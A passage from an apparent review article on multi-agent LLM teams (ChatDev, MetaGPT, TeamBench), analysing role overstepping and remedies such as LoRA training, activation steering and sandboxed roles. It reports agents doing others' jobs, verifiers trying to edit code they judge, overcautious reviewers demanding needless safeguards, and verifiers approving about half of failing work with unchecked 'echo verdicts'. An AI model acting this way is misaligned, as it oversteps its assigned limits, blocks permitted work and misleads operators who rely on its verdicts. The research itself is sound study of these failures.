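The new workflow has a similar problem. It sends the program back for more work until the CTO agent confirms that the team has dealt with every review, up to a fixed limit. This makes one agent responsible for final approval, which should close a responsibility gap, but it also adds rounds of work and checking. No version in the comparison had the extra rounds without the single approver, so either change could account for the five-task difference. Giving one agent a veto doesn't always help, as the overcautious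 Reviewer in Yang and colleagues' team showed.

A second experiment, with AG2, is more informative because it tested better instructions and new roles separately. The original team had two agents and attempted the same 200 grade-school math problems six times. One variant kept the team but rewrote the prompt, adding a rule for unsolvable problems and a section on verification. The other replaced the team with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

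| Version of the AG2 team | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialized roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the specialized team did not outperform the original by a statistically significant margin. With GPT-4o it did, but it only matched the original team with the better prompt. Dividing the work among specialists therefore achieved no more than giving the existing team clearer instructions. The prompt's rule for unsolvable problems removes ambiguity, so role theory may explain some of the prompt's benefit, but the same rewrite also added the verification section, so the two effects can't be separated.

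### Does design matter more than the model?

Cemri and colleagues conclude that many of these failures come from organizational design and coordination rather than the limits of individual agents. They cite accident researchers, such as Charles Perrow, who argue that even organizations of capable people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. They also conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures.

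The repairs to ChatDev and AG2 changed the design but kept the same model, so they can show that design matters but not that it matters more than the model. In the runs with open-weight models, which varied both, the model mattered more. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cut the number of failure labels by a factor of 2.7 in either framework, while moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut it by a factor of 1.4 with either model.

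With stronger models the order reverses, and the framework matters more than the model. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Which matters more therefore depends on how much the models differ and how much the frameworks differ. A team with a good model probably has more to gain from a better framework than a team with a weak model does, but these data don't support a general ranking.

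The category names may have led readers to the stronger reading. "System design issues" is a heading for five behaviors, though it sounds like a finding about causes. How often those behaviors occur also depends on how hard the task is. With AG2 and GPT-4o in both cases, the annotator assigned 0.53 design labels per run on grade-school problems and 1.19 on olympiad problems.

*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier workshop version of the taxonomy, had 18 failure modes in four categories, one of which was "organizational breakdowns". The final version has no category with that name, so organizational failures can be counted by category only in the workshop version.

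### What developers report

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* examined 944 closed bug reports about multi-agent problems from 21 projects. It classified 36 (3.8%) as role issues, comprising the 30 faulty role assignments and 6 wrong tags mentioned earlier. In one faulty assignment, a run in the CAMEL framework couldn't proceed because the scores for matching a role to the user were too low. This is a fault in the program that assigns roles, and it can occur no matter how clear the role descriptions are.

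The researchers identified a cause for 19 of the 36 role issues: seven were problems in the workflow, six in creating or running agents, five in connecting components and one in configuration. None of their 14 categories of causes covers a vague or contradictory role description. Of the 17 role issues with a recorded solution, five needed a configuration change, a category that includes rewording a prompt.

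Some problems that a role theorist would count as role problems are listed under other headings. Developers filed 62 reports about coordination and handoffs between agents, 7 about tasks that the right agent didn't handle, and 4 about tasks that ran twice. Adding these to the role issues gives 109 reports, or 11.5%, which is as loose a bound as MAST's 51%. The tools category includes a question from an AutoGen user about why an agent could use another agent's tools, which is a failure to enforce roles. The communication category includes a bug in Google's agent toolkit, where a wrong tag made agents treat each other's messages as user input.

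Bug trackers are also a poor place to look for role ambiguity. Developers use them to report faults in a framework that somebody else maintains, but they usually write the role descriptions themselves and can fix a vague one without reporting it. The same selection bias weakens the study's conclusion that most orchestration issues come from weak coordination rather than limitations of individual agents, since few people would report a weak model to a framework's maintainers.

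### Finding the agent to blame

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked which agent caused each failure and at which step, rather than classifying failures by type. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 teams. One team is Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the other 126 to answer particular questions.

Their central idea is the decisive error. In a failed run, the pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if replacing agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one would make the run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted accordingly. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

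Under this rule, a role specification can never be at fault, because the developer wrote it before the first step and it belongs to no agent. Suppose that in the expenses team the programmer misreads the dates and the reviewer, whose instructions don't mention running the program, approves it. Correcting either action would save the run. The programmer acted first, so the programmer gets the blame, and the record omits the gap in the reviewer's instructions. Most failures of checking will be left out in the same way, because a check comes after the error it should have caught.

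The annotations also show that it is hard to identify the cause of a failure from a log. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Deciding whether the agent erred because of its role is even harder, since the annotator must imagine how the run would have gone with a different role description.

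### How other taxonomies treat roles

The newer taxonomies mostly leave roles out. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts ten failure modes by whether they appear in an agent's reasoning, in its actions or in the control of the run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways a team can fail when one organization controls all of its agents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labeled 3,211 failed debates. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. None of the three taxonomies has a category for roles, so the table gives the closest entries.

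| Source | What the researchers classify | Closest entry to a role failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Behavior in traces | An agent breaks its role specification |
| *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | Developers' bug reports | The software fails to assign a role or stores a wrong role tag |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent and step that caused a failure | None |
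| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Where a failure appears in a trace | The model's input lacks essential information, or the agent doesn't follow an instruction |
| Reid and colleagues | Risks for an organization to assess | Agents wrongly assume what others know or intend, or pursue goals that work against each other |
| Pitre and colleagues | Behavior in failed debates | A moderator or hierarchy fails |

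A taxonomy without a role category can still help answer this question. *Diagnosing with Insights* separates failures in which the input lacked essential information from failures in which the agent didn't follow an instruction. This is close to the distinction between role ambiguity and disobedience, and MAST has no equivalent. An annotator who also had the role specifications could pick out the cases of missing information in which a duty was missing. Other lists divide lost information more finely. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes AgentAsk, a system that distinguishes four kinds of failed handoff, including gaps in the data and drift in what a reference points to. In the expenses example, the planner's dropped remark about dates would count as a failed handoff, not a role failure.

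### Debates with and without roles

Pitre and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to testing what causes failures. They gave the same questions to pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. Some teams had explicit roles, such as Skeptic, Verifier and Synthesizer, and others had none. Roles had no detectable effect on how often the debates failed.

On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Adding a supervisor made the group's answer swing back and forth less often, but the debates failed about as often as before. Missing information therefore explains these failures much better than missing roles do.

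Error labels alone would do little to explain why debates failed. About 91% of 500 successful debates contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The main difference was that agents in failed debates agreed too early on a wrong answer and didn't recover from it.

The comparison is narrow. It tested explicit roles against no roles, and both kinds of team may have been equally clear about what to do. In a debate, every agent answers the whole question without depending on another agent's work, so a role is little more than a point of view. If unclear roles do most damage where agents depend on one another, as research on people suggests, the damage should appear in teams like ChatDev, where the tester can't start until the programmer has written the code.

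## ChatDev: agents that do each other's jobs

Two research groups have counted how often ChatDev's agents do one another's work, and both then tried to stop it. When the agents ran on models of seven or eight billion parameters, the groups found overstepping in 43% to 81% of tasks. One group retrained the models and the other steered them, and each method removed at least four-fifths of the overstepping. The programs also improved, but the two groups disagree about how much.

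### A simulated software company

In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a user types a request, such as a Gomoku board game, and a simulated company takes it through design, coding and testing. Coding consists of writing the program and then completing it. Testing consists of a review, in which agents read the code, and a system test, in which they run it. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles: chief executive officer (CEO), chief product officer (CPO), chief technology officer (CTO), programmer, reviewer, designer and tester.

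Only two agents talk at a time. The instructor says what to do next, and the assistant does it. They stop when they agree, when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. ChatDev then passes the agreed result to the next phase, but not the conversation. This keeps each agent's input short, but a reviewer never sees why the designers made their choices.

Qian and colleagues list "role flipping" among the problems that arise when agents simply exchange replies, and they wrote the prompts to prevent it. They also built in one role reversal. During code completion, review and testing, the assistant may question the instructor before answering, for instance about the exact name of a library. Without this step, the quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309. People often deal with an unclear role by asking for missing details, although ChatDev's agents ask about the task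 and not about their duties. The step is not active in the design phase, where the CEO and CPO work.

Deleting the role descriptions did more harm, cutting quality to 0.221. But the descriptions also contained information about the product, so the test removed some of the task information along with the roles. A programmer whose role mentioned a preference for graphical interfaces built them, and without that text it wrote command-line programs.

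The size of that drop also depends on how the quality score is calculated. ChatDev multiplies three numbers: completeness (the share of programs without placeholder code), executability (the share that compile and run) and consistency (how similar the request and the code are in meaning, according to a language model). Later papers average the three. Deleting the roles lowers the average by 17%, compared with 44% for the product. Neither score measures whether the program does what the user asked.

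In January 2026, ChatDev's developers replaced the simulated company with what OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* calls a general-purpose platform, where users define their own agents and workflows. The project page now lists the simulated company as the legacy version.

### A reviewer that writes the code

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a run in which the code reviewer overstepped its role. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested the Planner, Executor and Reviewer team.) The task was to write a program about cultural facts, but the programmer's version only printed a greeting. The reviewer's instructions were only to give its highest-priority comments and suggest revisions. It first followed them, noting that the program offered no cultural facts and no way for a user to interact with it, and listing the changes needed. Then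 it wrote "Here is an updated version of the code" and produced a new program.

The criticism was accurate, and the new code may have worked. But the reviewer had now written the code it was supposed to judge, and the programmer had received a finished rewrite along with a request to do the same work.

One explanation from role theory is that the reviewer's instructions gave it some license to fix the code itself. Cemri and colleagues found that ChatDev's original reviewer prompt lists fixing bugs among the reviewer's abilities, and Yang and colleagues kept the original role instructions. Alternatively, the model may well have learned to follow criticism with corrected code, because chat models answer many users who paste in faulty code and want it repaired. The type of fault may also have contributed. Qian and colleagues found that missing functions were the most common subject of ChatDev's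 code reviews, at 35% of the discussion, and the quickest way to explain a missing function is often to write it.

Yang and colleagues also measured overstepping role by role, on 2,000 tasks with the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| ChatDev role | Tasks in which it overstepped |
|---|---|
| CEO | 35.7% |
| CPO | 31.9% |
| Code reviewer | 18.5% |
| Programmer | 1.4% |
| CTO | 1.2% |
| Tester | 0.7% |

MetaGPT, the other simulated company, had a similar pattern. Its product manager overstepped in 19.2% of tasks and its project manager in 15.7%, while no other role exceeded 2.1%.

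The programmer's low rate fits the habit explanation, because writing the program is both its job and what the model tends to do anyway. The CTO and the tester are harder to explain. Their original prompts ended with the same instruction as the reviewer's, to write a response that solves the request, yet they almost never overstepped, so that instruction can't be the whole cause. The reviewer's permission to fix bugs might account for the difference, and deleting only that phrase would be an easy way to test this.

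### A score for role clarity

Zhou and colleagues wanted to score how well agents keep to their roles and to be able to use that score in training. They compute it in six steps.

1. A language model converts each role description, and each agent's record of messages, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers representing the text's meaning.
2. For every agent *i* and every role *j*, they take the cosine similarity *s*<sub>ij</sub> between the agent's behavior and the role's description. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
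3. They apply a softmax to each row, replacing *s*<sub>ij</sub> with exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/τ) divided by the sum of such terms in the row. Each agent's row now consists of positive shares that add up to 1. A smaller τ exaggerates the differences between them.
4. They subtract the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every agent matched its own role and no other, nothing would remain.
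5. They take the Frobenius norm of the remainder, which means squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root.
6. The score is 1 / (1 + norm), so a perfect team gets 1.

In an example with two agents, a CEO and a CPO, and τ set to 0.1, the CEO's messages might have a similarity of 0.724 to the CEO description and 0.700 to the CPO description. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.56 and 0.44. If the CPO's shares are 0.56 for its own description and 0.44 for the CEO's, subtracting the identity matrix from the matrix of shares leaves two entries of −0.44 and two of 0.44. The norm is 0.88, and the score is 1/(1 + 0.88), or about 0.53. If each agent's share for its own description were 0.95, the norm would be 0.10 and the score about 0.91.

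These are close to the scores that Zhou and colleagues report for Qwen before and after training. When two agents' messages resemble both descriptions equally, the diagonal shares are 0.50 and so is the score, which is the midpoint of the scale. Untrained Qwen scored 0.533 and untrained Llama 0.501, so the measure hardly separated the CEO's behavior from the CPO's. These scores don't necessarily mean that the agents overstepped their roles, because two executives discussing one product will use many of the same words even if each sticks to its own duties.

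Zhou and colleagues found most of the overstepping in the opening conversation between the CEO and the CPO, and they trained only those two agents, which is why the example has two. A "role clarity" score of 0.91 for ChatDev therefore doesn't cover the reviewer, the programmer or the other agents.

### How they detect overstepping

Zhou and colleagues separately measure the overstepping rate, the share of tasks in which an agent crosses its role boundary at least once in ten turns. Their test relies on the marker that agents write to end a conversation with a decision. When they collected training examples, they kept only conversations with a correct marker and treated these as free of overstepping.

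The marker is a poor measure of whether an agent stays in its role. A CPO that keeps to its duties but forgets the marker appears to have overstepped, while one that designs the whole program and then signs off correctly does not. Zhou and colleagues report each rate twice, once for correctly formatted markers and once for malformed ones that still convey a decision. For untrained Qwen, the rate is 46.4% under the strict standard and 67.0% under the lenient one, the opposite of what one would expect if a missing marker were the sign of overstepping. After training, the two rates are nearly the same (8.4% and 9.0%), so some of what the model learned was formatting.

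Models of this size often have trouble with formats, even in studies that aren't about roles. *MASLab* (2025) examined failures in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 57% on the MATH benchmark.

### What training on good examples achieved

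Zhou and colleagues trained with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The training goal had two parts. The first was ordinary imitation, in which the model learns to predict the text of the conversations that passed the marker test. The second was a penalty of −log(*p*), where *p* is the agent's diagonal share from step 3.

That penalty is nearly the reported score in another form, since both depend on the diagonal shares, so a rise in the score after training on it is to be expected. The training conversations are also fixed text, so the penalty cannot change their words, only how the model converts them into vectors. The model being trained produces the behavior vectors, while the original model produces the vectors for the role descriptions. The score can therefore rise without any agent behaving differently.

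Zhou and colleagues measured the penalty's effect by training both agents with and without it and testing them on 500 tasks from SWE-Dev, a collection of requests to add features to existing software.

| Training | Qwen overstepping | Qwen score | Llama overstepping | Llama score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.533 | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Imitation only | 10.6% | 0.521 | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Imitation and penalty | 8.4% | 0.908 | 0.2% | 0.853 |

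Imitation accounted for almost all of the reduction in overstepping. Adding the penalty prevented overstepping in another 11 of Qwen's 500 tasks and allowed it in one more of Llama's. The role clarity score stayed close to 0.5 in teams that had nearly stopped overstepping, and jumped only when the researchers trained on it directly. The score doesn't measure overstepping, since it hardly moved when overstepping fell from 43.4% to zero.

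Which agent needed the training also differed between models. With Qwen, training only the CPO cut overstepping to 18.0%, while training only the CEO left it at 40.6%. With Llama, training only the CEO cut it to below 1%, while training only the CPO left it at 15.6%. The role descriptions were the same in both cases, so which role goes wrong depends largely on the model.

To test whether the programs improved, Zhou and colleagues used the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), a set of 1,200 software requests assembled by Qian and colleagues. On these requests, overstepping with Qwen fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, and quality (now an average) rose from 0.677 to 0.691. With Llama, overstepping fell from 62.3% to zero and quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676. In summarizing their results, Zhou and colleagues pair the rise to 0.691 with the fall from 46.4% to 8.4%, although those figures come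 from different tasks. They also mislabel the quality score as a "task success rate".

With Qwen, detected overstepping disappeared from two-thirds of the tasks, but average quality rose by only 0.014, and the share of programs that ran fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.6%. Either the overstepping was mostly harmless, or much of what was detected was not overstepping.

### Steering an agent back to its role

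Yang and colleagues intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. As a language model processes text, each layer passes the next a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In activation steering, researchers add a suitable vector to the activations, which can push the model toward a certain kind of output.

The method needs two things for each role, the first of which is a steering vector. Yang and colleagues ran the model on many subtasks, with and without the role instruction, and recorded the activations at the last token in one chosen layer. The steering vector, **v**, is the average difference between the activations with and without the instruction. It represents what the role instruction typically changes inside the model.

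The second is a detector. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the agent's activations to distinguish conversations in which the agent overstepped from an equal number in which it didn't. At any moment, the detector converts the current activations **h** into an estimated probability of overstepping, *p*.

At every token, the software then replaces **h** with **h** + α*p***v**, where α is a fixed base strength (1.2 for Qwen). When the detector estimates a probability *p* of 5%, the software adds only 0.06 of the steering vector, which has almost no effect on the model. At 90%, it adds 1.08 of the vector, slightly more than the shift that the role instruction normally produces. The effect is roughly like repeating the instruction just as the agent is about to ignore it.

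In the cultural facts example, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer announced its new code. With steering on, the reviewer made the same criticism but, instead of writing code, said the programmer should add a source of facts, a way to select and display them, and proper handling of user input.

Yang and colleagues compared this with ChatDev's original prompts and three other remedies, all applied only to the CEO, the CPO and the reviewer. One adds a warning to the prompt, along with one example of good behavior and one of overstepping. Another has the model GPT-4o judge every response and, if it finds overstepping, send the agent an explanation and a request to try again. The third is LoRA training on good examples, following Zhou and colleagues. These are the results for Qwen on the SRDD requests:

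| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Warning and two examples | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Judge and retry | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| LoRA training | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Steering | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

Steering also performed better with Llama and in MetaGPT. Across the four combinations of model and framework, it raised quality by 10% to 11%, made the teams at least 1.5 times as fast and cut token use by 27% to 39%. Preparing it took about a ninth as much computation as LoRA training. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so developers can't use it on a closed model run by another company.

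### Less overstepping, worse programs

The researchers also tried steering at a fixed strength, without the detector. In ChatDev this cut overstepping further, to 5.9% of tasks, but quality was 0.821, compared with 0.838 with the detector. In MetaGPT with Llama, both overstepping and quality were also lower without the detector, at 6.8% against 7.8% and 0.742 against 0.761.

Fixed steering prevents more episodes of overstepping because it doesn't rely on a detector, which can miss some. But it also steers agents that were doing their jobs properly, and Yang and colleagues saw it produce meaningless or abnormal text in some of those cases. The vector contains everything that the role instruction tends to change, which probably includes tone and length as well as duties. Adding it at full strength to activations that already reflect the instruction produces activations that seldom occur in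 the model.

The study's measure of overstepping makes the fixed version look better than it is. The GPT-4o judge had instructions to ignore whether a response was correct, complete or even well formed. A reviewer that writes gibberish therefore passes, because it is not doing the programmer's job. A team could reach zero overstepping without producing anything useful, so a developer who tunes a system to lower this rate should also track the quality of its work.

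Steering only when the detector's estimate exceeded 50% didn't solve the problem either. ChatDev's overstepping rose to 9.8%, and quality was 0.822, about the same as with constant steering.

### Did the programs improve because agents kept to their roles?

Yang and colleagues report that ChatDev tasks in which an agent overstepped its role had 21% lower quality and took 86% longer than tasks without overstepping. Task difficulty alone could explain both differences, since hard tasks lead to worse programs and to longer conversations, which give agents more chances to overstep.

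Even if overstepping caused the entire gap between tasks with and without it, reducing it would not explain all of the improvement. Given the original average of 0.755 and a 42.7% overstepping rate, tasks without overstepping must have averaged about 0.829, assuming the gap comes from the same set of tasks. Eliminating overstepping would be expected to raise the average only to that level, but the steered team scored 0.838 with some overstepping left. By the same calculation, a task without overstepping took 249 seconds, while the steered team needed only 211. Steering must therefore have helped in another way too, perhaps by making agents briefer or more attentive to the rest of their instructions.

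About half of the quality gain comes from the consistency measure, which compares the request and the code as texts. The share of programs that ran rose from 87.1% to 95.5%, which is more convincing evidence that the software improved.

The other remedies help distinguish overstepping caused by unclear roles from disobedience of clear ones. The warning with two examples changes only the role specification, and it cut overstepping by about two-fifths. It also achieved 69% of the quality gain from steering, though only 37% to 52% in the other three combinations of model and framework. Role theory predicts these improvements if the original prompts left the boundaries unclear. But the warning may also have helped by repeating a rule that was already clear.

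The retry method tests whether agents overstep even when they know the boundary, because an agent that gets a retry has just read a description of how it overstepped. This team still produced 257 overstepping responses, compared with 987 under the original prompts, even though the same judge did the final count with the same criteria, which should have favored this method. At least some of those agents knew the boundary and crossed it again, which suggests a weak model or a strong habit. Steering supports this reading because it only strengthens an instruction already in the prompt, without adding information about the role or resolving contradictions.

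### Two estimates of what training gains

Both groups tested LoRA training with the same framework, models and 1,200 requests, but their results for Qwen differed. Zhou and colleagues found a quality gain of 0.014, and Yang and colleagues found 0.075, more than five times as much. Both found a gain of 0.059 for Llama.

Yang and colleagues trained the code reviewer as well as the two executives, and a reviewer that leaves the code alone might affect the program more directly. But they also trained the reviewer with Llama, where the two studies' results agree. The starting points may matter more, since 97.1% of Qwen's programs already ran before training in Zhou and colleagues' version, which left little room to improve, compared with 87.1% in the other study. The untrained team's average consistency score was 0.36 in one study and 0.69 in the other, so the two groups probably computed it with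 different language models. Completeness, the simplest of the three measures, rose by almost the same amount in both (0.027 and 0.025).

The baselines for overstepping disagree even more. With untrained Qwen on the SRDD requests, Zhou and colleagues detected it in 81.3% of tasks and Yang and colleagues in 42.7%, even though Yang's group checked three roles instead of two. The GPT-4o judge is more believable than the other method. The researchers labeled a sample of 100 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets matched in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role. The judge is accurate enough to establish a drop from 43% to 8%, but perhaps not to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

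Both studies tested models from 2024 small enough to run on a single graphics card, and measured quality only on writing a small program from a short request.

### Why other researchers found 1.5%

Disobeying a role made up only 1.5% of the failure labels in Cemri and colleagues' MAST dataset. This figure is not directly comparable with rates above 40%, because the two measure different things.

| Source | Team | Figure | Share of what |
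|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | SWE-Dev tasks with any overstepping by the CEO or CPO |
| Yang and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | SRDD tasks with any overstepping by the CEO, CPO or reviewer |
| Cemri and colleagues | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | 45% | Runs with role disobedience |
| Cemri and colleagues | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4% | Runs with role disobedience |
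| Cemri and colleagues | Seven frameworks, various models | 1.5% | All failure labels |

Much of the difference comes from using different denominators. The 100 CodeLlama runs in ChatDev had 801 failure labels of all kinds, so the behavior that affected 45% of runs made up only 5.6% of labels. A rate per task can also be high when the rate per turn is low. If an agent has a 6% chance of overstepping on each turn, and the turns are independent, it will overstep at least once in 46% of ten-turn conversations.

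Model size accounts for another large part of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that overstepping in ChatDev fell from 55.9% of tasks with their smallest Qwen model to 35.8% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The further drop to 4% at 32 billion parameters seems too steep for size alone to explain. The larger model was specialized for programming, and the definitions of overstepping differ. Yang and colleagues' judge also checked one agent's response for one fault, while MAST's annotator read an entire trace for 14 faults and probably overlooked more of each.

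MAST also pools ChatDev with frameworks that have few roles to confuse, such as a two-agent team solving math problems. Its 1.5% figure applies to that mixture, and a developer running a ChatDev-like team on a small model can expect a rate nearer to 45% of runs. Three groups, using a marker, a judge and a general list of failures, found rates between 43% and 46% for models of this size. The close match is partly luck, because the roles and tasks differed. None of these counts includes a current model, but the benchmark TeamBench tests newer ones.

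## TeamBench: role limits in prompts and role limits in software

ChatDev's role limits exist only in its prompts, so nothing stops its reviewer from writing the program it should judge. In May 2026, Yubin Kim and colleagues released TeamBench, a benchmark whose software can block such actions. Blocking them cut verifiers' attempts to edit code by nearly three-quarters, but the teams completed no more tasks. Verifiers also approved about half of the failing work they judged, which was a more serious problem.

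### Three roles in separate containers

TeamBench has 851 task templates, 650 of them based on bug reports from open-source software. Each task comes with a full specification, a short brief, a workspace (the folder of files to work on) and a grading script that runs a fixed set of checks. A planner, an executor and a verifier each work in a separate container, an isolated environment that holds only the files that role may use. Forbidden files aren't in the container, so an agent can't reach them with any command.

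| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full specification | yes | no | yes |
| Read the short brief | yes | yes | no |
| Read the workspace | no | yes | yes |
| Edit the workspace and run commands | no | yes | no |
| Write the final verdict | no | no | yes |

All three agents can send messages. No single agent can read the full requirements, edit the work and certify it, so a planner that finds a tricky case has to message the executor about it. In the 161 templates the researchers wrote themselves, some critical requirements appear only in the specification.

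The role prompts are short and mostly clear, but two of them assign a duty without the means to carry it out. The executor is supposed to ask the planner if the requirements are unclear, but the team works in a single pass, so Kim and colleagues list failure to ask for clarification as not applicable to their benchmark. The verifier has to check every requirement, but it can't run the program and can only read the code and the executor's test logs.

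### Five conditions and an index

TeamBench runs the same task in five conditions to measure what each role contributes. In Solo, one agent has the specification and every tool. In Restricted, one agent has the tools but only the brief. Full has all three agents, No Plan leaves out the planner, and No Evaluate leaves out the verifier. A run passes if it satisfies every check, and its partial score is the share of checks it satisfies.

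The Teamwork Necessity Index combines three of the partial scores:

(Full − Restricted) / max(ε, Solo − Restricted)

The numerator is what the team gains over an agent that hasn't seen the specification, and the denominator is what a single agent gains by seeing it. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The index is 0 if the team does no better than the uninformed agent, 1 if it matches the informed one, and above 1 if it beats both.

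One task is to repair a software project written in three languages, where only the specification shows which of three file layouts is correct. The Restricted agent chose the wrong layout and scored 0.10. The Solo agent read the specification but spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the project, and scored 0.45. The full team scored 1.00. The index for this task is therefore (1.00 − 0.10) / (0.45 − 0.10), or about 2.57. Kim and colleagues report 2.00, so they may cap the index.

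A high index doesn't always mean a large gain. If Restricted scores 0.44 on a task, Solo scores 0.46, and the team scores 0.48, the index is also 2, although the team gained only 0.04 over the uninformed agent.

### Blocking the verifier's edits

The researchers compared prompt-only roles with enforced ones on 25 tasks, with two variants of each, using models from three companies. They planned 450 runs, 150 for each of three conditions, and got 400 valid ones.

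| Condition | Valid runs | Pass rate | Turns that broke a role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only roles | 150 | 42.7% | 6.4% |
| Enforced roles | 148 | 40.5% | 6.2% |
| Enforced roles, shared history | 102 | 48.0% | 8.9% |

The shared-history result is unreliable because 48 runs are missing due to a usage quota on one model. If the missing runs count as failures, the shared-history pass rate falls to 32.7%.

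The pass rates of prompt-only and enforced teams did not differ significantly. But if one treats the two groups of runs as independent, the data are compatible with enforcement lowering the pass rate by as much as 13 points or raising it by as much as 9. Kim and colleagues matched the runs by task and model, which should narrow that range somewhat. A large benefit from enforcement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

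Enforcement changed how the agents behaved. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only runs and 72 times in the enforced runs, where the software blocked the edits. But executors did planning work more often, 416 times compared with 261. The combined count fell only from 517 to 488, which helps explain why the overall rate of role violations barely changed.

Enforced executors probably plan more because enforcement also takes information away. A prompt-only executor can still open the specification. An enforced executor has only the brief and the planner's messages, and if those leave gaps, it has to work out a plan itself or stop. The researchers' rubric counts this planning as a violation, but it looks more like an agent covering a responsibility gap.

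If verifiers' edits had been a major cause of failure, preventing most of them should have raised the pass rate noticeably. Perhaps the edits repaired about as much as they broke. Or perhaps preventing them helped, but the executor's loss of access to the specification canceled the benefit. An experiment that blocked only the verifier's edits and let every agent read everything would separate these explanations. In ChatDev, agents that overstepped less also produced better programs, but the method that reduced overstepping probably improved their work in other ways too.

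Enforcement is useful even without a higher pass rate because it can stop a verifier from rewriting the code and then approving its own work. When a verifier does this, an operator who sees only the verdict can't tell that no independent check took place.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

Kim and colleagues then tried every assignment of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) to the three roles. This gave 27 different teams, each of which attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade:

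| | Verifier approved | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work that passed the grader | 285 | 20 |
| Work that failed the grader | 384 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 384 of the 778 failing submissions (49.4%) and rejected only 6.6% of the passing ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that these verifiers pass work by default and do not function as a quality gate. That conclusion understates how reliable the rejections were, since 95% of them were correct. Approvals were much less reliable. The grader passed 43% of approved submissions, compared with 28% of all the submissions verifiers judged.

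The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, time limits or missing verifier turns. Counting these missing verdicts as rejections, and assuming that all 942 runs failed the grader, lowers the share of failing work that verifiers approved to 22.3%. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, since a team without a verdict has not checked its work. Verification failed in 66.5% of all runs, counting both missing and wrong verdicts.

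GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing work, Haiku 60% and Gemini 77%. But Gemini gave a verdict in only 29% of its runs as verifier, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4 Mini, so the 77% is based on 113 failing submissions that may not be typical.

Some of the approvals may also have been correct, because the grading scripts are imperfect. On tasks whose graders passed an audit, verifiers approved 38.7% of failing work. Kim and colleagues also asked three models to judge 285 runs without seeing the grader's result, and the models agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance (kappa of 0.07).

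The verifiers failed in several ways. Some wrote a one-line approval, and others wrote what the researchers call an echo verdict, which argues that the work is complete without checking it. Verifiers could also do harm by asking for too much. In one task, which involved a bug in the web framework Django, the executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score, but the verifier demanded an unnecessary safeguard. The executor overcorrected and broke one of the original tests. The full team scored 0.25 on this task, while the team without a verifier scored 0.33.

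Models can also err toward rejection. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that a model writes to check work, rather than agents that read the work and give an opinion. In one set of experiments, about a third of the 222 verifiers rejected every submission, and these accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. Such a program is useless, but its failure is much easier to notice than a tendency to approve bad work, because testing it on one correct example exposes the problem.

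### People under the same limits

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people, covering 21 tasks. In 12 sessions one person worked alone with full access. In 17, one person worked with two agents, and in 11, three people took the three roles. The tasks differed between these groups, so their scores are not directly comparable.

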